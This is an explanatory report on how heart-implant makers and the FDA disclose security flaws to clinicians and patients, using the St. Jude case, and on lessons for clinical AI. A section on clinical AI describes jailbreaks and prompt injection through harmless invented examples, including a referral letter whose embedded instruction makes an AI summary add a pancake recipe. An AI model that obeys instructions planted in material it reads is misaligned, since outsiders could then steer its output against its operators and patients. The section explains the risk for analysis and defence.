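# Telling patients about security flaws: the record of implanted heart devices and its lessons for clinical AI

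## What counts as a security flaw in a heart implant, and in clinical AI?

Pacemakers and implantable defibrillators are small computers that keep a person's heart beating properly, and they can have security flaws. In the United States, the companies that make them and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, have had to decide several times what to tell patients with flawed implants, and when. This is difficult because would-be attackers can read any public warning, and a badly worded one may scare patients off a treatment that keeps them alive. Makers of clinical AI (systems that advise clinicians or patients, write clinical notes, or make care decisions such as renewing a prescription) now face a similar decision when someone finds that their product can go wrong. The question is whether the norms developed for heart implants suit the people who rely on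 clinical AI.

### The implant and the machines around it

A pacemaker keeps a slow heart beating at a steady pace. According to the Cleveland Clinic, a defibrillator delivers a shock when the heart's rhythm becomes life-threatening. Many defibrillators can also pace. A resynchronization device helps the chambers of a failing heart beat in step. In the medical literature, all of these are called "cardiac implantable electronic devices," but "heart implant" is a plainer name. A doctor places the implant under the skin of the upper chest and runs insulated wires from it into the heart. The implant usually stays there for years.

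In that time doctors need to check the battery, read the record of the patient's heart rhythm and sometimes change the settings. A radio link lets them do this without surgery. The FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Affecting Medtronic Implantable Cardiac Devices, Programmers, and Home Monitors* (2019) describes the two machines that communicate with the implant in Medtronic's system. The programmer is a computer that clinic staff use to read and adjust the implant during the operation and at later visits. The home monitor sits in the patient's house, reads the stored data and sends them on by telephone line, cellular network or wi-fi. Most implants cannot connect to the internet by themselves, according to *Patient informed consent, ethical and legal considerations* (Torgersen, Schulz and colleagues, 2024). They connect through a bedside monitor or the patient's phone, and the data go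 to the maker's servers before they reach the clinic.

An intruder could start at several points along this chain. On the radio link, someone close to the patient might send commands that only a clinic should send. The home monitor's internet connection is open to people much farther away. *ICS Medical Advisory*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, concerns a home monitor flaw that a highly skilled attacker could exploit remotely. According to the American Hospital Association (2017), an unauthorized user could then change the programming commands to the implant and, among other things, drain its battery quickly. Programmers connect separately to the maker to download software updates, and the 2026 review *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* includes a 2018 FDA notice about a weakness in that connection.

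How worried anyone should be about a flaw depends a good deal on how close an attacker must get to the patient. An attacker using the implant's radio link has to get near one particular person. A flaw in a monitor's internet connection or in the maker's servers can be exploited from a distance and may expose many patients at once.

The chain now also includes remote access to clinics' programmers. Biotronik, another implant maker, sells a system that lets its representatives view or control them from a distance. *Clinical experience with remote programming of cardiac implantable electronic devices* (Prasad, Tietz and colleagues, 2026) reports 38,943 such sessions in the United States between April 2022 and April 2025. The representative had control in 93% of them. Nobody reported an adverse outcome, but several of the authors work for Biotronik. The study concerned convenience and satisfaction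 and did not test resistance to attack.

### A laboratory attack and a vice president

Public concern about security flaws in heart implants goes back to a laboratory experiment in 2008. Kevin Fu of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Tadayoshi Kohno of the University of Washington and the cardiologist William Maisel led a team that examined a defibrillator containing data for an imaginary patient. The model had been on the US market since 2003, according to the abstract of their paper, *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators*. According to a general summary from the University of Washington, the team could read the patient's name, date of birth and diagnosis. They could also switch off the therapy, so the device would not respond to a dangerous heart rhythm, and make it deliver a shock that could cause one. They left some details out of the paper and proposed three defenses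 that would not draw on the implant's battery, including one that would sound an alarm for the patient.

In answers that the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced in March 2008 (*Hacking Medical Devices*), the researchers called the risk low and wrote that "patients should not be alarmed". They said that an attacker would need skill, malice and equipment close to the victim, and that they knew of no patient harmed by such an attack. Medtronic, which made the device, answered that it knew of no incident in more than 30 years of wireless use. Schneier agreed that the benefits of the implants far outweighed the risk, but objected that a company's not having heard of an attack is weak evidence that none is possible. His objection is fair, and it applies equally to the researchers' remark that they knew of no harmed patient, although they had at least looked for the weakness.

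CBS News' *Cheney's heart device altered to prevent assassination* reported that in 2007 the doctor of Dick Cheney, then US vice president, ordered the maker of Cheney's defibrillator to disable its wireless feature, for fear that a terrorist could use it to kill him. The public learned of this only in October 2013, after the television series *Homeland* had built an episode on a similar plot. "I found it credible," Cheney said of the scenario. In the BBC's *Dick Cheney*, a security consultant said that a successful attack would have been unlikely, and a risk specialist thought a strong electromagnetic field much more likely than a hacker to disrupt such a device. Cheney's case was unusual because he had enemies with resources and a doctor who could give orders to the manufacturer. For most patients, disabling the wireless feature would mean giving up remote checks that do them some good.

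### What the FDA means by vulnerability, threat and exploit

News stories tend to run together the existence of a weakness and its use against somebody. The FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016), a set of non-binding recommendations to makers, keeps them apart:

- A **vulnerability** is a weakness that a threat could exploit. It may lie in the information system, in the procedures and controls around it, or in how people behave.
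- A **threat** is any circumstance or event that could do damage through an information system, by way of unauthorized access, the destruction, disclosure or alteration of information, or a denial of service.
- An **exploit** is an instance in which a threat has actually exercised a vulnerability, by accident or on purpose, in a way that could affect the device's safety or essential performance, or that uses the device as a route into another system.

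A radio link that accepts commands from strangers is a vulnerability even if no stranger ever sends one. A person with the equipment and a motive is a threat, and the exploit happens when that person transmits. The 2008 team demonstrated a vulnerability. As of 2024, Torgersen and colleagues knew of no public case in which an implant patient had been attacked, so patients have had to hear about attacks that could happen.

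The FDA also defines patient harm narrowly, as physical injury or damage to health, including death. The loss of confidential records does not count, though other laws may protect them. By that standard, the readable name and diagnosis that the 2008 team found would not be a patient harm. The agency classes the remaining risk of harm as controlled if it is acceptably low and uncontrolled if it is not.

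Makers can respond with a fix, which removes the vulnerability or lowers its risk to an acceptable level. If the fix has to wait, they can recommend a compensating control, a safeguard outside the device's own design. In the FDA's example, a device works without the hospital network, so the maker tells the hospital to block access to the device from that network. A message to users can be part of the remedy if it gives them a way to lower the risk to an acceptable level, but the FDA considers a remedy incomplete if the message only announces the problem.

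Outsiders are often the first to report a vulnerability. In coordinated disclosure, the procedure most of the security profession favors, the finder tells the maker privately and allows time to confirm the problem and prepare a fix. The two then publish at an agreed time, sometimes with a government agency as go-between. The delay keeps the details from attackers while the product is still vulnerable. Patients also don't learn of the flaw during the delay, and those who would want to know sooner have no say in when it is disclosed.

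### What clinical AI does, and how much of it alone

"Clinical AI" covers products with very different degrees of automation. Decision-support software might flag a scan that deserves an early look, warn that two drugs interact or suggest a diagnosis, but the clinician decides. Note-writing tools record the consultation and draft the entry for the patient's file, which the clinician is supposed to correct and sign. In both cases the output goes through a trained person before it affects the patient, and how much protection that gives depends on how carefully the person reads it.

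Patient chatbots answer people directly, usually with no clinician in the conversation. They generally don't order treatment, but people may act on their answers. Athni's *Regulating AI Chatbot Impersonations of Medical Professionals* describes companies that market an "AI doctor" while their fine print denies that the product practices medicine. Some chatbots that people consult about their health were never medical products. In May 2026 Pennsylvania took legal action against Character.AI, a platform where users create characters to talk to, over chatbots that allegedly posed as licensed professionals. One claimed to be a psychiatrist and gave a made-up Pennsylvania license number.

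A few systems go further and make the decision themselves, and Utah has been the testing ground. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can adjust how an existing rule applies to a particular AI product for a limited, supervised period, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The first pilot lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. In October 2026, the state approved another that lets an AI from Nolla Health write new prescriptions for acne.

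Nolla's system assesses the patient's symptoms and chooses from a short list of skin treatments, with no visit to a doctor. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of supervision. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, physicians review the AI's decisions afterwards, so someone may be using a prescription cream before any doctor has looked at the case. After that, physicians check a weekly sample, so a doctor may never look at a given case.

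The state has been careful about what it agreed to. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts twelve months from the day the product becomes available and is not an endorsement. A user whom the product physically harms can still seek a remedy under any law it does not waive. Acne is a cautious place to begin, since a poor choice of cream will seldom do lasting damage. The agreement matters more as a model, because the same schedule for loosening review could be applied to drugs for which errors are more dangerous.

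### Three ways for clinical AI to go wrong

A flaw is any defect that can make a system harm patients, whether or not anyone attacks it. For clinical AI, it helps to separate three cases, illustrated here with invented, harmless examples.

A jailbreak is user input that makes an AI model break its own rules. Suppose a hospital sets up a chatbot to discuss only appointments, and a patient persuades it to write a poem. The poem is harmless, but it shows that users can get the chatbot to break the hospital's rule.

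In a prompt injection, an AI system follows instructions contained in material it reads, against the wishes of its user or operator. For example, someone writing a referral letter might include an instruction for any AI that summarizes the letter to add a pancake recipe. If the doctor's summary ends with the recipe, that person has steered the AI system without ever logging into it.

The third case is an unintentional error with no adversary. A note-writing tool might regularly write "fifteen" when patients say they walk "fifty" minutes a week. The mistake can appear in thousands of files before anyone notices the pattern.

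The FDA's terms fit some of these cases better than others. Prompt injection fits best, because it involves an outsider, a weakness and an effect on the system that its operator did not authorize. A jailbreak fits less well, because the person responsible normally has every right to use the product and may be the patient whom the bad answer would hurt. The misheard number hardly fits at all. The FDA's definition of an exploit allows for accidents but still requires a threat, which in the agency's sense works through things like unauthorized access or altered information. None of that happens when a tool mishears someone. But a wrong number in the file matters to the patient whether or not there was an attacker, and a disclosure rule that covered only attacks would leave this patient out.

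### Who stands between the maker and the patient

The chain of communication from the maker of a heart implant to the patient is fairly short. One company makes the implant and usually the monitor, programmer and servers too. It can trace a device to a clinic and usually to a patient. The clinic knows its patients by name and sees them regularly. Makers normally write to clinicians, who tell patients, and the FDA can address clinicians and patients publicly. The weak point is the information clinicians have to pass on. Torgersen and colleagues found that hospitals receive only limited information from makers about the devices they buy, and the doctor who must explain a software flaw is seldom an expert in software.

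Clinical AI usually involves at least two companies, compared with one for an implant. A model supplier makes the underlying AI model. A deployer, which may be a software company or a hospital, adds its own instructions and safeguards and puts the model to clinical use. Either can introduce a flaw, and the one that finds it may not be able to repair it. Who else is involved depends on the product. Decision support and note-writing tools reach the patient through a clinician, and the patient may not know that AI was used in the visit. A chatbot has no clinician to pass on a message, although its deployer may have an email address for every account. On Character.AI, the user who created the character is also involved, but Pennsylvania directed its case at the company alone. The Nolla pilot involves reviewing physicians and a state office as well as the company.

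A supplier's AI model may also be built into many products. An implant maker that discovers a flaw knows which of its devices have it and which clinics to write to. An AI supplier may know only its direct customers, not which clinics they serve, let alone which patients.

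## Who must tell whom about a flaw in a medical device, and how fast?

It is not obvious whether American law requires an implant maker that finds a flaw to write to the affected clinics or their patients. The maker's firmest legal duties are to the FDA. Mostly, the agency recommends telling doctors and patients, encourages it by waiving paperwork, or orders it in serious cases.

### How a maker rates a flaw

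The FDA's postmarket guidance of December 2016 is the main text on what a maker should do about a vulnerability in a device already on the market. It is only advice, so a maker may satisfy the law in another way. The guidance covers old models as well as new ones. It also covers software that is itself a medical device, so it can apply to some AI products.

The maker first rates how easily someone could exploit the vulnerability. The probability is hard to estimate because there is seldom any data on how often attackers will try or succeed. When they lack such data, device makers conventionally assume a reasonable worst case or treat the event as certain. The FDA accepts this but suggests using a scoring system instead, such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Its score depends on factors such as whether an attacker needs physical access or can work over a network, how complex the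 attack is, and whether working attack code exists.

Next the maker rates the harm that a patient would suffer if someone did exploit the vulnerability. The FDA offers a five-step scale from a standard on risk management for medical devices:

| Level | Harm to the patient |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Inconvenience or temporary discomfort |
| Minor | Temporary injury or impairment that needs no professional medical care |
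| Serious | Injury or impairment that needs professional medical care |
| Critical | Permanent impairment or life-threatening injury |
| Catastrophic | Death |

The maker then plots the exploitability and severity ratings on a matrix to decide whether the risk is controlled or uncontrolled. Safeguards already in place make a "controlled" label more likely. The FDA presents its matrix only as an example and concedes that some cases will not be clear-cut, but it still wants the maker to choose one of the two labels every time.

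One of the FDA's examples concerns an implantable defibrillator or pacemaker. A researcher tells the maker that an unauthorized user could reprogram the device, and the maker traces the problem to a hardcoded password, one built permanently into the product. The maker rates exploitability as moderate. The flaw could cause permanent impairment, life-threatening injury or death, which puts severity in the top two levels of the scale. Together, these ratings make the risk uncontrolled, even though the maker knows of no case in which anyone has exploited the flaw. If an equally exploitable flaw could cause nothing worse than brief discomfort, the conclusion could well be different. The FDA similarly compares a thermometer that an attacker could cause to misread with an insulin pump whose dose an attacker could change.

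The same weakness can also be a controlled risk in one device and an uncontrolled risk in another, depending on the rest of the design. In another pair of examples, a maker learns that its device has an unused open communication port. The risk is controlled if the design stops anyone from loading unauthorized software remotely, so that an attacker would need physical access. It is uncontrolled if nothing in the design prevents this and the new software could compromise the device's safety.

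This leaves much to the judgment of the maker, which rates its own product and has something to gain from the milder label. The FDA guards against overly optimistic ratings mainly by recommending that makers document how they reach these decisions. For class III devices, the highest-risk class, which includes heart implants, it also recommends that makers include their conclusions in their annual reports to the agency.

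The FDA does not count the loss of private data as patient harm, so a privacy flaw is normally classed as a controlled risk. In the agency's example, strangers can read patients' health information in a laboratory analyzer's database but cannot alter it. The maker classes the risk as controlled and fixes the flaw with a routine update that it does not have to report, but it tells its customers about the problem and the secure setting. If someone takes the records, the separate federal rule on breaches of health information may require hospitals and their contractors to give notice.

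### What the 30-day and 60-day marks are for

The two best-known deadlines in the guidance make sense only in light of an older reporting rule, Part 806 of the federal device regulations. *Reports of corrections and removals*, in the government's online edition of those regulations (the eCFR), requires a maker to report to the FDA in writing when it corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health. The maker has ten working days from starting the correction. The report covers any known injuries, the number of devices, and the names and addresses of those who received them, along with copies of everything the maker has sent out about the problem. Filing it is not an admission that the device hurt anyone.

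A routine update for a controlled risk generally needs no such report. A maker must report an uncontrolled risk, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the Part 806 requirement if the maker meets four conditions:

- The maker knows of no serious adverse events or deaths associated with the vulnerability.
- As soon as possible, and no later than **30 days** after learning of the vulnerability, it informs its customers and user community, identifies interim compensating controls and develops a plan to bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level.
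- As soon as possible, and no later than **60 days** after learning of the vulnerability, it fixes the problem, validates the change and distributes the fix, so that the remaining risk is acceptable.
- It is an active member of an information-sharing organization, a body through which companies and government exchange news of threats and vulnerabilities, and it gives that body whatever it sends to customers.

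Both periods run from the day the maker learns of the vulnerability. A maker that learned of one on March 1 would have until March 31 to inform its users and until April 30 to get a fix to them. A compensating control can sometimes serve as the long-term solution if it lowers the risk enough. No control should introduce more risk than the original vulnerability.

The 30-day message must at minimum do four things:

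1. describe the vulnerability and its likely impact, as the maker currently understands them;
2. state that the maker is working to address the risk of patient harm as quickly as possible;
3. describe any compensating controls;
4. state that the maker is working on a fix, or offer layered defenses that make an exploit less likely or less harmful, and promise word when a fix becomes available.

Such a message can therefore go out a month before there is anything to install. The list does not cover the benefits of keeping the device or what a worried patient should do in the meantime. The FDA gave separate advice on wording in 2021.

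The 30-day and 60-day limits are conditions for exempting a maker from reporting a flaw to the government, though they are often mistaken for a duty to warn patients within 30 days and repair the device within 60. A maker that misses either limit loses the exemption and must file a Part 806 report with the FDA. Even a fast maker may have to report. In the FDA's pacemaker example, the maker notifies the appropriate people and distributes an emergency patch within 60 days, but it must still report because it is not an active member of an information-sharing organization. Failing to address an uncontrolled risk is more serious, because the FDA may then treat the device as violating the law and take enforcement action.

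This is a sensible trade. The ten working days under Part 806 begin when the maker starts a correction, so that deadline does little to hurry a maker that is still deciding what to do. The FDA's two time limits begin when the maker learns of the flaw. If the maker informs users and fixes the flaw quickly, the agency forgoes a prompt report, and for a class III device it may receive the details only in the next annual report.

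The drawback is that the public sees less. Members of an information-sharing organization can ask for protected treatment of what they submit. If it qualifies, the government cannot release it under freedom of information law, and regulators cannot use it. This may encourage companies to speak frankly to one another, but it may also leave patients with nowhere to look up a flaw if their clinic doesn't tell them about it.

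The exemption does not apply once the maker knows that the vulnerability has been involved in a death or serious injury. A separate rule, Part 803, already requires makers to report such events, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause them if they recurred. If an event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, a provision in the eCFR requires the maker to report it to the FDA within five working days of becoming aware that action is needed.

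### Does anyone have to tell each patient?

The 30-day message goes to "customers and user community". The 2016 guidance defines eleven terms, but neither of these. A hospital that buys implants is plainly a customer. In one example, the FDA counts "user facilities", such as hospitals, among device users. Elsewhere it refers to "patients and users", as if they were different groups, yet it also lists patients among those who share responsibility for security. On the most natural reading, patients may belong to the user community, but a maker that wrote only to clinics could fairly argue that it had met the condition.

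Manufacturers should be able to find the patients they need to notify. The FDA's *Medical Device Tracking* says the agency can order makers of certain devices to track each one to the individual patient. FDAnews' *FDA Adds Device to Its Tracking List* includes pacemakers and implantable defibrillators among the devices already listed. The FDA's guidance on tracking says the purpose is to make notification and recall easier when a device presents a serious risk that needs prompt attention.

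The FDA can also compel a maker to use such records. Section 518 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (*Notification and other remedies* in the U.S. Code) lets the agency order notification when a device presents an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health and there is no more practicable way to remove that risk. The order must require notice to the people at risk, unless the agency decides that telling them would endanger their health more than not telling them. Even then, the order must require the health professionals who treated them to arrange for them to be told about the risk and anything they can do to reduce it. The exception therefore changes who tells patients, and perhaps how, but does not allow the risk to be kept from them permanently.

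A stronger power in the same section applies when there is a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death. The FDA must then order the maker to stop distributing it and to notify health professionals and facilities. If the FDA then orders a recall, the order must provide for notice to the individuals at risk, but it may not require them to return the device.

These powers are a backstop for when a maker's own notices fall short. In March 2022, the FDA used the notification power against Philips Respironics, a maker of breathing machines, over foam that could break down inside them. The company had begun its recall almost nine months earlier, in June 2021, but the agency judged the company's efforts to notify people inadequate. *FDA slams Philips for slow CPAP recall, further boosting competitors' positions* (Boyle, 2022) described the order as rare. The case did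 not involve computer security, but it shows how long patients can wait for adequate notice when the agency must decide whether to step in.

None of these rules automatically requires a maker to tell every patient about every vulnerability, or even about every uncontrolled one. A maker must notify individuals when the FDA orders it to under section 518. Otherwise the maker decides, with the agency's advice, how widely to send its warning, and the clinic decides what to pass on.

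### How a software update becomes a recall

In device law, a recalled device often doesn't have to go back to the factory. Under the eCFR's *General Provisions* for Part 806, a maker carries out a correction when it repairs, changes, relabels or checks a device, among other steps, and leaves it where it is used. New software for a pacemaker can therefore be a correction while the pacemaker stays in the patient's chest.

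A correction becomes a recall when the FDA considers that the product violates the law and that the violation is serious enough for legal action. According to the FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*, makers carry out almost all recalls voluntarily. The agency then assigns a class:

- **Class I:** there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious harm to health or death.
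- **Class II:** the product may cause temporary or reversible harm, or the probability of serious harm is remote.
- **Class III:** the product is not likely to cause harm.

Part 806 requires reports for Class I and Class II recalls but only record-keeping for Class III. An update for a controlled vulnerability is usually an "enhancement" rather than a recall. So two patients may receive much the same kind of update, one as routine maintenance and the other as a recall. Many people know that word from faulty cars, and a patient who hears that the pacemaker has been recalled could easily suppose that it has to come out.

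In a recall, the maker writes to its "direct accounts", the businesses or institutions it supplied, and where appropriate asks them to notify their own customers. The FDA wants the letter to be short and specific, with no promotional material. A recall strategy sets how far down the supply chain the recall should reach, possibly to the individual user, and how many recipients the maker should check on afterwards, from all to none. The agency reserves public warnings for urgent cases in which other ways of preventing use seem inadequate. It also publishes a weekly list that includes recalls, though few patients are likely to read it.

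### What section 524B added in 2023

Until 2023, the FDA relied largely on recommendations to get device makers to plan for future vulnerabilities. Congress changed this with section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, passed in December 2022 and effective March 29, 2023. The section, titled *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* in the U.S. Code, requires anyone applying to market a "cyber device" to submit a plan to monitor, identify and address vulnerabilities "in a reasonable time", with procedures for coordinated disclosure. The applicant must also list the product's software components and make updates available. It must release updates for known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle that it can justify. If a critical vulnerability could cause uncontrolled risks, it must release an update as soon as possible, outside that cycle.

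The law defines a cyber device as one that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The FDA interprets the ability to connect broadly, counting radio links and even the short-range magnetic link between an implant and a clinic's programmer. An implant that can reach the internet only through a bedside monitor can therefore still qualify.

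The section may not cover older implants, however. Its duties apply only when a maker applies for approval, so a model already on the market is exempt until its maker seeks approval for a change. The FDA still has its earlier powers over these older models. Because implants stay in the body for years, patients at the same clinic may have devices subject to different rules.

Section 524B does not set a number of days for telling users or require notice to patients. The details are in the FDA's guidance on applications to market a device, which the agency reissued in June 2025 and again in February 2026. The current version is *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026). *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the latest reissue replaced references to the agency's old quality rules with references to the new ones, which suggests that the advice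 on disclosure carried over from 2025.

Under that advice, a maker should have a plan ready before anything goes wrong. The plan should name the staff responsible and the sources they will watch for reports of vulnerabilities. It should give a timeline for developing and releasing patches, with reasons, and describe how the maker will handle coordinated disclosure and tell customers about coming fixes. The FDA's wording on patients is softer. A footnote says that disclosure procedures "may include procedures to inform device users, customers, patients" and others in health care, so a maker could leave patients out of its plan without contradicting the footnote.

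The agency does ask that security instructions for patients or caregivers be understandable to people with limited technical knowledge. It also recommends that makers tell users when security support will end, if the date is known, and warn them that the risk can be expected to grow after that. This matters for implants because patients cannot easily replace them when the software gets old.

The 2016 guidance remains in effect. The 2026 document supplements it, as the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) shows. The 2026 document replaces only earlier guidance on marketing applications, the June 2025 version and an older one from 2014. The FDA also refers makers to the 2016 text for advice on coordinated disclosure and for examples of controlled and uncontrolled risk. The agency has added a note to its copy that the text predates the quality rules in force since February 2,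 2026, and that makers should check those rules too. The 30-day and 60-day conditions are unchanged.

### Europe's scattered notices

In Europe the comparable document is the field safety notice. When a maker identifies a problem with an implant, it must notify the national regulator and issue a notice meant to prevent further incidents. The regulator may also issue its own alert to doctors and patients. European Union rules in force since 2021 were supposed to make the notices easier to follow through a common database, but the relevant part of the database is late. For now, anyone who wants the notices has to search each country's website separately.

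Ren, Baruffini and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical significance of field safety notices concerning implantable pacemakers and defibrillators*, used software to search for notices published from 2014 to 2024 in 20 countries, 14 of them in the European Union and the others including Britain and the United States. A search by device category found 625 records. A search by the names of makers and products added 331, about a third of the total, which someone relying on the official categories would have missed. Removing duplicates reduced the 956 records to 121 unique notices, so each had appeared nearly eight times on average.

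Four reviewers then sorted the notices by type of problem. Electrical and electronic faults were the largest identifiable group, at 26%, and premature battery discharge was the most common specific complaint. Another 40% were classed as "no apparent event" because they updated earlier notices. When the team traced these back, 31% of the underlying problems were electrical and another 31% concerned software. Ren and colleagues list unauthorized access to a computer system among the problems that makers reported infrequently.

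The study shows clinicians that a notice about a heart implant is much more likely to concern its battery than its security. It is weaker evidence of how many vulnerabilities these devices have, because it counted notices, and a maker might never have issued one for a vulnerability it judged harmless and repaired in a routine update. Ren and colleagues recommend that each country set up a group of experts to review the notices and tell doctors and patients what to do about them. A clinician now has to do much of that work alone, for products from several makers, before telling patients.

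## What were patients told about the flaws in St. Jude Medical's heart implants?

On August 25, 2016, an investment firm announced that it was betting against the shares of St. Jude Medical, a Minnesota maker of pacemakers and defibrillators, because hackers could break into its devices. Over the next 600 days, the FDA published three notices about the devices, the first in January 2017. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* lists 18 FDA security notices from 2013 to 2025, and that one was the earliest about a heart implant. Abbott Laboratories bought St. Jude in January 2017 too, so the later letters carry Abbott's name.

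| Day | Date | Who told whom | Advice to patients | Was a fix ready? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | August 25, 2016 | Muddy Waters and MedSec told investors and the public | Unplug the home monitor (from MedSec's medical adviser) | No |
| 137 | January 9, 2017 | The FDA told patients, caregivers and doctors | Keep the home monitor plugged in | Yes, for the monitor; other flaws remained |
| 230 | April 12, 2017 | The FDA wrote to Abbott | None | Not applicable |
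| 368–369 | August 28–29, 2017 | Abbott told doctors; the FDA told patients, caregivers and doctors | Discuss the pacemaker update at the next regular visit | Yes, at a clinic |
| 600 | April 17, 2018 | The FDA issued a public notice | Have the defibrillator update at the next regular visit | Yes, except for two older model families |

### A report written for investors

Muddy Waters is a short seller, which means it borrows shares, sells them, and makes money if it can buy them back at a lower price. It got its information about St. Jude from MedSec, a Miami start-up that had spent more than a year looking for security flaws in devices from four leading makers. According to the Bloomberg report quoted in Super Punch's *Carson Block, the renowned short-seller and founder of research firm Muddy Waters* (2016), MedSec approached Muddy Waters about three months before publication. Under coordinated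 disclosure, MedSec would have told St. Jude first, but the company found out at the same time as its shareholders.

Muddy Waters wrote mainly about money. According to Fierce Biotech, it predicted that St. Jude would lose nearly half its revenue for about two years, because the devices might be recalled and repairs would take at least that long. Muddy Waters' founder, Carson Block, also warned that tens of thousands of Americans were living with "ticking time bombs". St. Jude's shares fell as much as 10% that day.

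In the copy of the report that Hedge Fund Alpha posted, Hemal Nayak, a heart-rhythm specialist at the University of Chicago, recommended that his patients unplug their home monitors and said he would implant no more St. Jude devices until the company fixed the problems. Nayak was MedSec's medical adviser and sat on its board, so the first instruction that patients could read about the flaw came from someone with a stake in the company that had found it. Unplugging the monitor would block an attack through it but also end the remote checks.

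### The maker's denial and two outside reviews

Within a day, St. Jude accused Muddy Waters and MedSec of publishing a false and misleading report (Newmarker, 2016, *St. Jude, Activist Investor Lock Horns Over Cybersecurity Report*). Trading in St. Jude's shares stopped that afternoon for the announcement, and the price then recovered the day's losses. In September the company sued both firms. The Washington Times (2017) describes the case as a defamation suit in a Minnesota federal court.

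Researchers at the University of Michigan had meanwhile reviewed the report and concluded that it was flawed and did not prove that the vulnerabilities existed (Pressman, 2016, *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say*). Their conclusion left open whether the devices were secure. In October, Muddy Waters replied in a court filing with a 53-page report supporting the claims from Bishop Fox, a security company it had hired. Because Bishop Fox was working for one side in a lawsuit, its support alone was limited evidence, but the FDA's own investigation later confirmed that there were vulnerabilities.

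The campaign also intensified. *Muddy Waters, MedSec Again Attack St. Jude Over Cybersecurity* (Crotti, 2016) describes a video on a website called Profits Over Patients, in which a man in a darkened conference room talks over ominous music about hundreds of thousands of patients in danger. The FDA was still investigating. It had told patients to keep using their devices, according to TimesLIVE's *Hired experts back claims St. Jude heart devices can be hacked* (2016). The advice was sensible, but a worried patient would have had to weigh it against a doctor's advice to unplug the monitor and a manufacturer's insistence that nothing was wrong.

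### January 2017: keep the monitor plugged in

The FDA published its first notice on January 9, 2017, and addressed it to patients and caregivers as well as doctors. *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Identified in St. Jude Medical's Implantable Cardiac Devices* (Payne, 2017) reprinted the text. The agency confirmed that an intruder could alter the home monitor and use it to send the implant commands that could drain its battery or cause wrong pacing or shocks. It had no reports of harm to patients and judged that the benefits of using the monitor outweighed the risk.

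St. Jude had a software patch ready and would install it automatically over the monitor's connection. Patients only had to keep the monitor plugged in and connected, the opposite of what Nayak had advised in August. Anyone who had followed that advice and missed the new notice would not get the fix.

The government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published a companion advisory the same day and updated it in February. The updated version, *St. Jude Merlin@home Transmitter Vulnerability (Update A)* (2017), explained that the patch would reach monitors over several months. It also extended the warning to monitors that clinics used for many patients, which made up about 0.1% of the total. The agency scored the vulnerability at 8.9 out of 10, just below the "critical" range, which begins at 9.0.

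St. Jude, by contrast, called the risks "extremely low" in a company statement reported in Cardiac Rhythm News' *St Jude Medical announces Merlin cybersecurity updates*, and said it was informing the public partly because of increased attention to them. The score and the statement are compatible because the score does not estimate whether anyone will try an attack, but few patients could have worked that out for themselves.

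The patch did not fix every flaw. *FDA, DHS Find Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in St. Jude Heart Devices* (Mezher, 2017) reports that an FDA spokesperson said the agency had concentrated first on the vulnerabilities with the greatest risk of patient harm. MedSec's chief executive, Justine Bone, and Nayak objected that some of the remaining flaws were serious and could let an attacker send unauthorized commands. The cybersecurity agency acknowledged that St. Jude was still working on other security issues. The FDA was vaguer in its notice to patients, writing that the patch addressed "the greatest risks" without saying what was left.

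The FDA had good reasons not to speak sooner. In August it had nothing but disputed claims from a firm that stood to profit from alarm, and it had to check them. Before the patch existed, patients could have done little except unplug the monitor, which has medical drawbacks. In Healio's *Cybersecurity concerns prompt discussion on remote monitoring* (2017), a cardiologist advised colleagues to reassure patients that remote monitoring was part of the solution, because it was associated with better outcomes and because frequent follow-up let patients get software updates.

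But the usual case for secrecy was much weaker here, because Muddy Waters had already said publicly where to look for the flaws. The wait was also long by the standard the FDA set in December 2016. If those time limits had applied from August 25, St. Jude would have had to inform its users by September 24 and distribute a fix by October 24 to keep its exemption from reporting. Whether patients should generally be told of a flaw before there is a fix is a larger question. In this case, the time the FDA took to confirm the claims is easier to defend than how little it said in January about the flaws that remained.

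### What the FDA found at the company

On April 12, 2017, the FDA sent a warning letter to the president of Abbott's cardiovascular and neuromodulation business. The letter contained no advice for patients, but it made St. Jude's denials look worse. The FDA made the letter public the next day, according to Reuters' *U.S. FDA warns Abbott Labs over heart device problems* (2017).

FDA inspectors had visited the company's plant in Sylmar, California, in February. According to the FDA's *Warning Letter Abbott (St Jude Medical Inc.) MARCS-CMS 519686* (2017), St. Jude had commissioned an outside security assessment dated April 2, 2014, more than two years before Muddy Waters published its report. The assessors found that several risks were not adequately controlled, but the company rated the remaining risk as acceptable. The assessors also identified an unlock code built permanently into the defibrillators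 as a hazard, while the company had counted it only as an emergency safeguard.

The FDA did not say that these were the same flaws MedSec found. Still, outside experts had told St. Jude that some risks were not under control, and the company's risk scores did not reflect their warning.

The inspectors criticized the January patch too. St. Jude had begun a pilot release on December 7, 2016, a month before the FDA told patients about the flaw, and completed the release before approving the work under its own procedure for corrective action. The company had not confirmed under that procedure that its checks on the patch were complete. In its January notice, however, the FDA had told patients that St. Jude had validated the patch. The patch may well have been sound, since CISA had reported in February that an independent security firm had verified it.

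Much of the letter concerned a separate battery fault that had led St. Jude to recall some of its defibrillators in October 2016. Lithium deposits could short-circuit the battery and drain it early. The FDA found that the company had left a related death out of presentations to its management and medical advisers in 2014, and that doctors implanted seven of the recalled devices after the recall began. For a patient with one of these defibrillators, the battery was a more pressing danger than the security flaws, which had caused no known injury.

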